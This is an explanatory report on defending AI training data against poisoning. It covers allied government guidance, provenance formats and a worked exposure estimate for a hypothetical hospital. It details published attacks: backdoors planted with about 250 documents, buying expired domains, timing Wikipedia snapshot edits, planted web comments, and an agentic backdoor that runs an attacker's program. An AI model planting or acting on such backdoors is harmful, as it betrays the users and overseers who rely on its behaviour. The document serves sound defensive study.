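# Data provenance and dataset security against hostile AI: how governments and companies do it together

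## What data provenance and dataset security protect against

Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and how it changed. Dataset security means protecting datasets from tampering, replacement and theft. Both are part of AI security because an AI system learns its behaviour from data, so anyone who can alter the data can change what the system does without touching its code. Data poisoning means deliberately inserting or altering data to do this. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), traces the idea back to before today's AI, to organised editing campaigns on Wikipedia and link farms that manipulated search engine rankings.

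### How a model takes its rules from data

Imagine a bank that wants to catch card fraud. It holds 10,000 past payments, each with an amount, a time, a type of shop and a label from an investigator: fraud or legitimate. The bank trains a classifier, a program that sorts new cases into such categories, and nobody writes down a rule for it. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make the average error on the past payments as small as possible:

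choose θ to minimise (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of payments, xᵢ is one payment, yᵢ is its label, and f_θ is the model with parameters θ. The developer chooses the form of the model and the loss function, which measures its errors, and the records supply the rest. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, a model flexible enough to distinguish one kind of payment from the others will give that kind a score equal to the share of its past cases labeled as fraud.

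Suppose 100 of the 10,000 payments are night-time gift-card purchases, and investigators marked 80 of them as fraud. The model gives the next such purchase a score of 0.8, and the bank blocks it because the score is above 0.5. Then someone with access to the records changes 40 of those 80 labels to "legitimate". The same code, trained on the altered records, gives a score of 0.4, and the purchase goes through. The intruder changed only 0.4% of the records. Accuracy on correctly labelled test data falls by only 0.6 percentage points, because the model treats every other kind of payment as before. If the bank drew its test records from the corrupted file, the altered model would even appear more accurate than the original.

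A model learns how to make decisions from its data, so anyone who can tamper with that data can influence the decisions. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by six security agencies from four countries, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), starts from this observation.

The bank's payment file is training data, meaning it is used to set or adjust a model's parameters. A large language model trains first on huge collections of scraped text (pretraining), then on a much smaller set of example answers (fine-tuning), then on human ratings of its output. Hershkovitz points out that the fine-tuning sets are easier to influence because they are narrow.

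Operational data is what a deployed system reads while it works, such as retrieved documents, stored memory, sensor readings and user feedback. Altering it changes what the system does without changing its parameters. AI agents, which take actions on their own, are more exposed. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a legal summary of allied guidance from May 2026, their reliance on outside data sources, third-party tools and memory gives attackers more ways in. In experiments reported in *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI agents tended to trust anything that looked like a scientific artefact, which suggests that attackers may need to do little to mislead them. User feedback can be both operational and training data, because developers often train on it later. NSA and its partners therefore want it handled to the same standard as training data.

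Some poisoners want to make a model generally unreliable, while others, like the bank's intruder, want particular outputs to go wrong. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the bank's model might catch fraud reliably except when a payment carries one particular reference code. Definitions of poisoning vary in scope. Hershkovitz's formal definition limits it to the training phase, although his summary also includes the knowledge sources that systems consult later. Many defenders take a common vocabulary from the US standards institute NIST, for which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

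"Hostile AI" means either an AI system that an adversary has corrupted and turned against its users, or AI that an adversary uses to attack other systems. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026), a trade-press report, relays the NSA's warning that attackers now use AI to automate every stage of an intrusion. It also mentions an August advisory about AI-generated scripts that probed Siemens industrial controllers. An intruder who uses AI to break into a system may also be able to corrupt another AI by altering training data stored there. An agent that breaks its operator's rules without an adversary's involvement is a separate problem.

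### Four questions about a dataset

Asking whether a dataset can be trusted can mean asking where it came from (provenance), whether anyone has altered it without authorisation since a known point in time (integrity), whether it is true (accuracy), or whether it is safe to learn from. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next.

Data can be tampered with even when its origin is known. LAION-2B and COYO-700M are web-scale datasets, collections of millions or billions of items from the public web. Their curators distribute them as lists of links, so a user knows exactly which address each item came from. But domain registrations lapse, and whoever buys an expired domain controls what the old address delivers. The downloader can therefore get a different picture from the one the curator saw, which is why NSA and its partners call the technique split-view poisoning.

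Integrity checks can show that a dataset has not changed since its release, but not that it is accurate. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, and a false edit made just before a snapshot is included before other editors can undo it. A cryptographic hash is a short fixed-length value computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Every faithful copy of that snapshot will have the matching hash and contain the false edit. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, states that checksums and signatures verify data against its source but do not cover anything that happened before publication. Similarly, content credentials, which are signed metadata stating a media file's origin and edits, give context for judging a picture but cannot establish that it shows the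 truth.

Accurate data can still be unsafe to train on. In clean-label poisoning, an attacker keeps the label correct but alters the item itself, too slightly for a reviewer to notice. An altered picture of a cat, correctly labelled "cat", can teach a model a false association. Most defences applied during training are largely ineffective against this kind of poisoning, according to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Accurate records can also skew a model without an attacker if they are repeated many times in the data.

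Official definitions do not always separate integrity from provenance. The US intelligence community's lexicon, which the 2025 guidance follows, defines integrity first as how far data can be trusted because of its provenance and lineage, and second as freedom from unexpected change. The narrower second meaning is easier to work with because an organisation can test it by checking whether a file still matches its hash.

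### The argument for defending the data

The argument for making data's origin and integrity a core defence has three premises: altering data before a developer collects it can be cheap, poisoning is hard to detect in a finished model, and removing it is expensive. It follows that an organisation should concentrate on the data that goes into a model. Sackley argues forcefully in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* that audits examine a model's outputs but leave the inputs that shaped it largely unchecked. This is an opinion piece, so it is useful as a statement of the position rather than as evidence for it.

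To show that poisoning takes few resources, Sackley relies on a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In that study, 250 malicious documents, about 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model reads), were enough to put a backdoor into a language model with 13 billion parameters. The trigger made the model produce gibberish, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*. That effect is crude, and a subtle and damaging one might take more documents. A stranger also might not be able to get 250 documents past a developer's filters. Hershkovitz himself calls such attacks on deployed language models largely theoretical so far, whereas the Australian Signals Directorate cites research in which about a quarter of organisations had been victims of poisoning.

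The claim that poisoning is hard to detect has better support, but it is somewhat overstated. A well-made attack keeps a model's accuracy on clean data within about 1% of normal, and an ordinary test set will not contain the trigger. Hershkovitz goes further and writes that the best detectors do little better than chance at realistic levels of poison. His footnotes for that claim lead to one 2025 preprint by Cristina Improta on AI code generators, which is narrow evidence for a conclusion about the whole field.

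The techniques for removing a learned behaviour from a model are immature by his account, and retraining is expensive. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties, also raises the possibility that a compromised model passes its loyalties on to its successors through the synthetic training data it produces.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion needs qualifying. Poisoning that is hard to detect in a model may be just as hard to detect in the data. A perfect record of the data's origin helps little if the approved source was itself corrupt. Draganov and colleagues, whom *AI Integrity* cites, found that data-level defences are insufficient against data poisoning. An attacker can also tamper directly with the parameters of a model that others download, and no record of training data will reveal it.

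The argument for prevention would also weaken if buyers could reliably test finished models for backdoors or repair them cheaply. For now, official advice leans towards prevention. The Australian agency says prevention is often more effective than detection for data risks, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, calls on organisations to vet their sources and keep validating provenance.

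### The joint guidance of May 2025

*AI Data Security* is the main joint government guidance on the subject. It was written by the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Recent documents may use another name for the NSA centre. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* refers to an NSA "Super Intelligence Security Center", after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

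The guidance is voluntary. The agencies call its contents "recommended practical steps" and supply them "as is", without warranty. In its release notice, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, CISA encourages defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt the steps. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, although parts of it are for dataset curators and companies that build large models.

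It covers three areas of risk:

- **The data supply chain**: datasets, and models built on them, that come from other parties.
- **Maliciously modified data**: poisoning proper, along with related problems such as missing metadata and duplicates.
- **Data drift**: change over time in the data a deployed system receives, for instance when an upstream feed switches from miles to kilometres.

Drift normally has no malicious cause, but operators have to tell it apart from an attack. The agencies' rule of thumb is that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an adversary. An adversary who makes changes gradually would defeat that rule. Hershkovitz also warns that a dormant backdoor, once triggered, can be mistaken for ordinary drift.

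Three of the guidance's ten general practices deal directly with where data came from and whether it has been altered: provenance tracking, integrity checks and digital signatures. A digital signature is a value made with a private key that lets others check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. The other seven are mostly standard information security: trusted computing infrastructure, access control, encryption, storage, privacy techniques, deletion and regular risk assessment. Several protect against theft more than tampering.

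The ten practices do not include screening for poisoned data. The agencies discuss it later, under the separate risks, where they call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and say that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods. An organisation could follow most of the list faithfully and still train on poisoned data from a reputable supplier.

Broader guidance followed in March 2026, when the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) revised its supply-chain advice with seven foreign partners. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* lists Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore among them. None of these four had signed the 2025 text. The revised advice covers data as one of five components, along with models, software, hardware and third-party services (NCSC-NZ, *Artificial intelligence and machine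 learning*, 2026).

Under the 2025 guidance, a successful strategy must ensure that nobody has tampered with the data at any point in the system's life. Nobody can meet that standard with data from the open web, as the agencies partly concede in their remarks on filtering. Hershkovitz proposes a more modest aim than "perfect trust in data". He thinks an organisation should be able to trace its data to a source and a point of entry, judge how far to rely on it, and have a plan for when it proves unreliable. He advises those who run government systems to assume that some poisoning will occur.

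Israel's National Cyber Directorate and its defence ministry's research arm supported the INSS project, and the primer mostly compiles other people's research. The primer's aim is still the more usable of the two because it allows for degrees. For example, the bank could keep a payment file of uncertain history for experiments but leave it out of the model that blocks cards.

### Why neither side can do this alone

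The bank owns its records and can protect most of them itself. Few AI users, including governments, have that much control. The Pentagon now gives its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, and the makers of such models train them partly on public data, as ExecutiveGov notes. The Pentagon did not gather that data. The companies hold any record of its origin, and they are the ones who can inspect it, clean it or retrain the models.

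A developer may notice odd documents in its web crawl, but an intelligence service is more likely to know who planted them and what else that group is doing. Governments are also large customers. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered US intelligence agencies to buy AI faster and widen their commercial partnerships. More contracts give agencies more chances to demand evidence about companies' data, though pressure to buy quickly discourages them from doing so.

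The plainest difference between governments and companies is legal authority, since a company can delete a poisoned file but cannot prosecute whoever made it. In November 2026 the US Justice Department set up a task force against foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who compromise American AI technology, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

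Incentives are another reason for government to be involved. Thorough screening slows development and can throw out good data, and Hershkovitz observes that many organisations prefer to accept some risk of poisoning, part of which falls on their customers. Governments also have gaps in responsibility. In Britain, according to Sackley, one department leads on AI safety, another body leads on cyber security and a third funds data infrastructure, but none is responsible for data integrity.

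Governments and companies usually work together on data provenance and dataset security through public-private partnerships, meaning any standing arrangements, with or without a contract, in which they share work, data or information. The NSA planned for such a partnership from the start of its AI Security Center. When its director announced the center in 2023, he placed it inside the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where, according to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023), the NSA works with private industry and international partners to protect the defence industry.

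## Estimating who could poison the data and at what cost

The intruder in the bank example had to change only 40 labels, but first needed access to the payment file. For every dataset an organisation uses, an exposure estimate gives rough figures for the access an attacker would need and the amount of data they would have to change. The organisation should make this estimate before choosing controls. Otherwise, its security team may spend its budget guarding a database that only four administrators can reach, while the model trains on web pages that any stranger can take over for a few dollars.

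### How to build the estimate

The organisation first lists the routes by which data enters, such as an internal database, a contractor's examples, a downloaded dataset, a web crawl or user ratings. For each route, it records who can write to it, how long a planted item must stay in place before someone collects it, and how many items an attacker would need.

Many planted items never reach the training set. If an attacker needs n poisoned items there, and each attempt has a probability p of ending up there, the attacker must make about n/p attempts. The probability is a product of three others:

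p = P(the attacker can place the item) × P(the collector picks it up) × P(the filters keep it)

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues applied this method to comments under web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several open training sets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. When they planted comments in stored copies of those pages, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text. Of the pages that got this far, 5.5% passed the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset. So p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

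An attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 186,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. Only about 6,300 of those would have a comment section, so the attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments, which software can do. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages. They posted nothing on live websites, and some of the comment sections they counted may block automated posting, so the true probability of poisoning a page could be lower.

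The same method can also rule out a route. An attacker can't poison Common Crawl by buying advertising space, even though anyone can buy it on thousands of websites, because Common Crawl stores pages before the advertisements load.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could alter datasets that developers were using at the time. The attacker could buy expired domains that a published list of links still pointed to, or edit Wikipedia just before a snapshot was taken.

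To estimate the cost of buying expired domains, the researchers studied ten lists of image links released between 2010 and 2022. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which of these domains were for sale and used prices from July 2023 to calculate how much of each dataset a given budget would buy. Less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images. For $1,000, the paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%, while its table gives 0.01% to 0.61%. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some of its domains had already expired by the day of its release.

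An attacker can only use a purchased domain to poison a dataset if people still download from it, so the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. The attack changed how the model classified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content, and found a domain speculator serving advertisements but no attacks.

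The Wikipedia estimate comes from records of past edits, because the researchers considered it unethical to vandalise pages. They worked out how accurately an outsider could predict when a snapshot would reach a given article and measured, over an 18-month period, how long unwanted edits lasted before being reversed. About a third of reversals took more than an hour. From these results, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They call the calculation conservative, but concede that editing limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker below that figure. Estimates for the 35 other Wikipedias they analysed ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Of these, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because their snapshots are more predictable.

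These figures are for 2022 and 2023. Six of the image datasets have since published hashes of their pictures, and the most popular download tool can now check them, which blocks the expired-domain attack for anyone who turns the check on. Three link-based datasets were released in 2023 without hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot weakness, and the researchers proposed randomising or delaying the snapshots.

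Wikipedia is a very small part of a modern training set. Graf and colleagues count it as 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so 6.5% of it would be about 0.004% of the whole. But English Wikipedia has about seven million articles, and 6.5% of those is roughly 450,000 documents. That could be far more than an attacker needs if an attack takes a fixed number of documents, but it is a trivial amount if the attack takes a share of the data.

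### The 250-document study

In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues), which reports the experiment behind the figure of 250 documents. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times.

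The researchers used perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, to measure how garbled the backdoor made the model's output. An increase of 50 meant the output was visibly garbled. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives their share of the largest model's training data:

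250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text and learned the backdoor just as well. If this holds for bigger models, collecting more web data does not reduce the threat, and it gives an attacker more places to plant the same number of documents.

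Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They used a partly trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples in the data. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

Fine-tuning took fewer examples. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language switch in GPT-3.5-Turbo. For that model, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number also depended on the learning rate, which controls how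 far each training step moves the parameters. With a set of 1,000 examples, they needed 20 poisoned ones at the highest rate they tried and 90 at the lowest.

The study has limits that affect how widely its numbers apply. It tested two behaviours that are easy to learn, producing gibberish and switching language, partly because they can be measured before a model has learned to hold a conversation. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch. Training on 50 to 100 corrective examples, in which the model answered German questions in English, greatly reduced it in GPT-3.5-Turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. These results overstate how well the defence would work in practice, because a developer who does not know what a backdoor does cannot write examples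 that correct it. The study did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the full process that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant.

### What studies in 2026 added

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent that can run commands on a computer fetches and runs an attacker's program whenever a trigger appears. They poisoned only the pretraining data, which totalled 100 billion tokens of web text. They did put their models through that later process, using clean data to train them into working agents.

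The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the pretraining data, about 500,000 documents, was poisoned. When the trigger was ordinary text that happened to appear in the user's own request, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command in about half of individual tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. When the attacker had to slip an unusual string into something the agent read, the model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, that figure was 1.4%, based on a single training run.

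Ten times the well-known 250 documents produced only a weak version of this backdoor. The figure of 250 applies to simple behaviours, so an organisation should not treat it as a general threshold. But the same experiment gives reason to doubt that clean training at the end will remove the effects of poisoning at the start. Poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

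Graf and colleagues got a more reassuring result with another kind of poison, which had no trigger and was meant to make models favour one company over a rival, such as one aircraft maker over another. When 0.1% of tokens were poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3.

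The two studies found opposite effects of model size. Larger models retained the backdoor better in Hu and colleagues' tests, but lost more of the bias during instruction tuning in Graf and colleagues' tests. This may be because ordinary training conversations overwrite a general bias but don't affect a response that needs a trigger. Neither study tested this explanation or used models close to the size of leading commercial ones, so extrapolating from either trend is risky.

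Adding clean data may not be a safe remedy either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect on small, publicly downloadable models. This result is surprising and comes from a limited set of models, but together with the 250-document study, it is a reason to record the number of suspect examples in a dataset as well as their percentage.

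### How much protection filtering gives

A common view is that commercial systems are hard to poison because their developers filter the data. Hershkovitz similarly judges that attacks on deployed language models are largely theoretical. Some evidence supports this. The Dolma 3 filters rejected 94.5% of the pages carrying planted comments. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and in Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document study.

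There is another reason to think that 186,000 pages, the number calculated above from their rates, would be too few for that backdoor. The calculation uses a threshold of 250 documents from an experiment in which they averaged 1,680 tokens, but the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words. All 250 comments would total fewer than 10,000 words, a small fraction of the experiment's 420,000 poisoned tokens.

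The filters removed most of the poison, but mainly because they reject most pages with comments for their low general quality. Pages with ordinary comments passed only slightly more often than pages with planted ones (7.2% compared with 5.5%). Well-written poison is more likely to get through. About two-thirds of the false claims that Graf and colleagues planted survived rewriting with their meaning intact, and the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments read like ordinary technical writing. Hu and colleagues point out that when an attack needs so few documents, a filter has to catch almost all of them.

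The strongest argument for the commercial developers is that their private filters may be much better than the open ones researchers test, though outsiders cannot check this. On the public evidence, filtering makes an attack by a stranger slower and less certain, especially if the attacker wants something complicated, but does not prevent it. Filtering offers much less reassurance to an organisation that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples, because the people who supply those examples do not have to get them through a web crawl.

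### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a campaign begun in January 2026, asks website operators to feed corrupted material to the crawlers that gather AI training data, with the aim of making models worse in general. The site owners participate willingly, so the first factor in the estimate is close to 1 on their pages, and the material can stay up indefinitely. It is unknown how much of the material crawlers collect and how much of that filters keep. Because the campaign is public, developers can also learn from it what to look for.

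General damage follows different arithmetic from a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models, one on clean data and one on partly corrupted data, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results, which change with the model's size and the length of training. The simplest mathematical analysis predicts a = 2, so a tenfold cut in the share would cut the damage a hundredfold. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and much of the paper is about why. The important point for an exposure estimate is that the damage depends on the poisoned share, so adding clean data dilutes this kind of attack.

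That makes a campaign of general sabotage far more work than planting a backdoor. To reach 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token dataset, the campaign would have to get 10 billion tokens past the filters, or about six million documents of the length used in the 250-document study. Halder and colleagues corrupted their data at random, and material written to look genuine might do more harm per document. None of the experiments described here used Poison Fountain's material, so they provide no evidence that it has affected a model. To show that it had, someone would have to compare the model with a similar one trained without the material, and only a developer could do that.

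### An exposure table for a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency and draft replies. It has three sources of data:

- 30,000 past messages and replies from its own record system, which 600 staff wrote over a year.
- 4,000 model replies from a contractor, whose 20 writers produced 200 each.
- 20,000 pages of public health information, which it will download from a published list of links.

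The hospital uses 50 poisoned examples as its planning threshold, the lower end of the main GPT-3.5-Turbo result. Of the links, 140 (0.7%) point to expired domains, which would cost about $1,100 in total to buy. The hospital and all its figures are invented, but 0.7% is within the range that Carlini and colleagues measured.

| Route | Who can write to it | How long it is open | What one attacker could place | Compared with 50 |
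|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, normal use | 600 staff, each under their own login | The year before the data is exported | About 50 replies | At the threshold |
| Hospital records, administrator account | 4 administrators, or an intruder with a stolen password | Any time before export | Up to 30,000 replies | 600 times |
| Contractor's examples | 20 writers | The six weeks of the job | 200 replies | 4 times |
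| Public pages, expired domains | Anyone with $1,100 | From now until the download | 140 whole pages | Almost 3 times |
| Public pages, comments | Anyone | From now until the download | 27 to 489 short comments | Uncertain |

The comment figures use Graf and colleagues' rates. About 3.4% of 20,000 pages, or 680, would have comment sections, and 489 planted comments would survive conversion to text. If the hospital filtered as strictly as Dolma 3, about 27 would remain. Counting the comment sections in the pages on the hospital's own list would give a better estimate, since health pages may differ from the web as a whole.

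The expired domains are the easiest problem to fix, because the hospital can delete those 140 links before downloading anything. Someone with an administrator account could do the most damage, but few people have one, and the hospital probably already has other reasons to guard these accounts. The contractor deserves the most attention. Any one of 20 people the hospital has never met could place four times the threshold, and their work goes straight into training.

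Reviewing a sample of the contractor's replies would help if the reviewer could recognise the poison. Suppose one writer has planted 50 bad replies and a nurse reads a random tenth of the total. If she recognises every bad reply she reads, the chance that she finds none is about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. If the bad replies are so subtle that she recognises only one in ten of those she reads, the chance rises to about 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%.

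The hospital should also test other thresholds, because 50 comes from one simple behaviour in one model. At 20 examples, the lowest figure in the GPT-3.5-Turbo tests, an ordinary member of staff could reach the threshold in about five months of normal work. At 250, no single staff member or contract writer could reach it, nor could someone who bought every expired domain. The administrator accounts stay far above both thresholds, but the argument for putting the contractor first depends on the threshold for the hospital's own model, which nobody has measured.

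## Recording where data came from

The contractor was the hospital's most worrying source because any of its 20 writers could place four times as many replies as the planning threshold. If one of them later proves dishonest, the hospital will need to know which replies that person wrote and which models were trained on them. It can find out only if its staff recorded both at the time.

### One dataset from delivery to model

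*PROV-DM*, a general model from the web standards body W3C, divides provenance into entities, activities and people. For a dataset, the entities are files and rows, and the activities are steps such as collecting, merging and labelling. Each activity turns some entities into others, so an investigator can follow the links in either direction between a writer and an AI model.

This is the hospital's record for the contractor's replies on the day they arrive:

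| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Contractor replies, version 1 (4,000 rows) |
| Source | Replies to invented patient messages, written for the hospital |
| Collector | The contractor, using writers W01 to W20, 200 replies each |
| Dates | Written 2 March to 10 April 2026, delivered 13 April |
| Method | Typed by hand from a style guide. "No AI drafting" (contractor's statement, unchecked) |
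| Licence | Hospital owns the text, internal use only |
| Transformations | None since delivery |
| Person responsible | The hospital's data manager |
| Models trained on it | None yet |

The method entry separates what the hospital knows from what the contractor told it. Every row of the data file also needs a writer code and a date, because otherwise the record describes the 4,000 replies only as a group.

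In late April the hospital merges this file with the 30,000 replies from its own system. Software deletes 1,000 near-duplicates, all stock answers by hospital staff, which leaves 33,000 rows. The merged dataset gets its own record, with the names and versions of both source files, the version of the merging script, the rule for spotting duplicates and a list of the deleted rows. The most likely mistake at this step is losing track of who wrote each reply. The hospital's file identifies authors by staff login and the contractor's by writer code, so a script that keeps only the columns the two files share will drop both.

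In May two nurses review the urgency labels on 3,000 messages and change 450 of them. The record of each change should include the old and new labels, the nurse, the date and the version of the triage rules she followed. NSA and its partners advise documenting any lasting change to an item, even cropping a picture, and storing the changed item as a new entry. If the nurses overwrote the labels, nobody could later tell their corrections from an intruder's changes, such as the 40 altered fraud labels at the bank.

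In June the hospital holds back 3,000 rows for testing and fine-tunes a model on the other 30,000. The record of the run gives the base model and its version, the dataset version, the list of rows used, the settings and the name of the resulting model. *AI Integrity* describes a much fuller record for frontier developers, with the parameters before and after each training step, the random seeds and the batch of data used, but says that storing all this would be a major bottleneck. The hospital can manage without the fuller record because the list of rows is enough to show which model learned from which replies.

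Suppose the contractor then discovers that writer W14 had a chatbot draft all 200 of his replies. The hospital searches for his code and within minutes finds 182 of the replies in the training rows, 18 in the test rows, and one model trained on them.

### The main formats

Anyone can keep such a record in a spreadsheet. A shared format matters when data passes from one holder to another, because it lets the recipient's software read the record and check that it is complete.

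The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, wrote its Data Provenance Standards for businesses that exchange data. The working group started with use cases from 15 industries and refined the standards over more than 150 sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024). The standards cover eight areas, which the Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists as source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions.

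The main public test of the Data & Trust Alliance's provenance standards comes from IBM, which helped write them. *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (IBM, 2024) claims that reviews of incoming datasets became faster, but gives no figures and acknowledges that other changes made at the same time contributed. People fill in forms more accurately when asked for facts they already have. IBM recommended, for example, asking which tool was used to anonymise data instead of whether the data was anonymised, because a correct yes or no requires knowledge of several legal definitions.

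The alliance then took its standards to OASIS, a standards body. OASIS (2025) named Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat as founding sponsors of the committee that would develop the standards. OASIS (2026) reported to members that a draft of version 1.0 had passed the committee's ballot with six votes, one more than it needed. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened the draft to public comment until 12 June 2026.

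Governments have had little visible part in this. The minutes of a December 2025 meeting (OASIS, 2025) list only people from IBM, Microsoft, Cisco, Red Hat and OASIS itself. Yet governments publish a lot of data. *Use cases and data source mapping* (OASIS, 2025) lists the fields for the US portal data.gov as title, description, publisher, issue date, coverage and licence, none of which records how an agency produced the data. Its entry for the European Union's portal does include provenance.

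Croissant, a format for machine-learning datasets from the consortium MLCommons, is much more widely used. Google Research's *Croissant* announced the format's launch with support from the dataset sites Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, and MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata. Version 1.1, published in January 2026, adopts the W3C model. It can link a dataset, a file or a single record to its sources, the processing steps and the people or software responsible. Britain's Open Data Institute worked on the format and released a Croissant plugin for CKAN, the software behind many government data portals.

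The figure of 700,000 is little evidence of recorded provenance, though. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a name, description, licence, web address, creator, publication date and list of files. It doesn't require a record of how the data was collected or what it was derived from, so a valid Croissant file can contain almost no history. Hashes are optional too, although the specification strongly recommends them for versioned datasets. Its opening example labels two 32-character values as SHA-256 hashes, but a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters in hexadecimal.

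Croissant records are usually made by uploading the data to a public site, which the hospital cannot do with patients' messages. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a tool that generates the metadata on the owner's own computer. Its developers ran it on more than 140 datasets, including the medical database MIMIC-IV with 886 million rows, and its output matched reference metadata 97–100% of the time in several fields of research. Software can read column names and file sizes from a folder, but a person still has to enter who wrote the replies.

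Content credentials apply to individual media files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes the specification. Governments have promoted this format more openly than the other formats, and the NSA and its partners recommend it for tracking "media and other data". It suits a newspaper's photo archive better than the hospital's rows of text.

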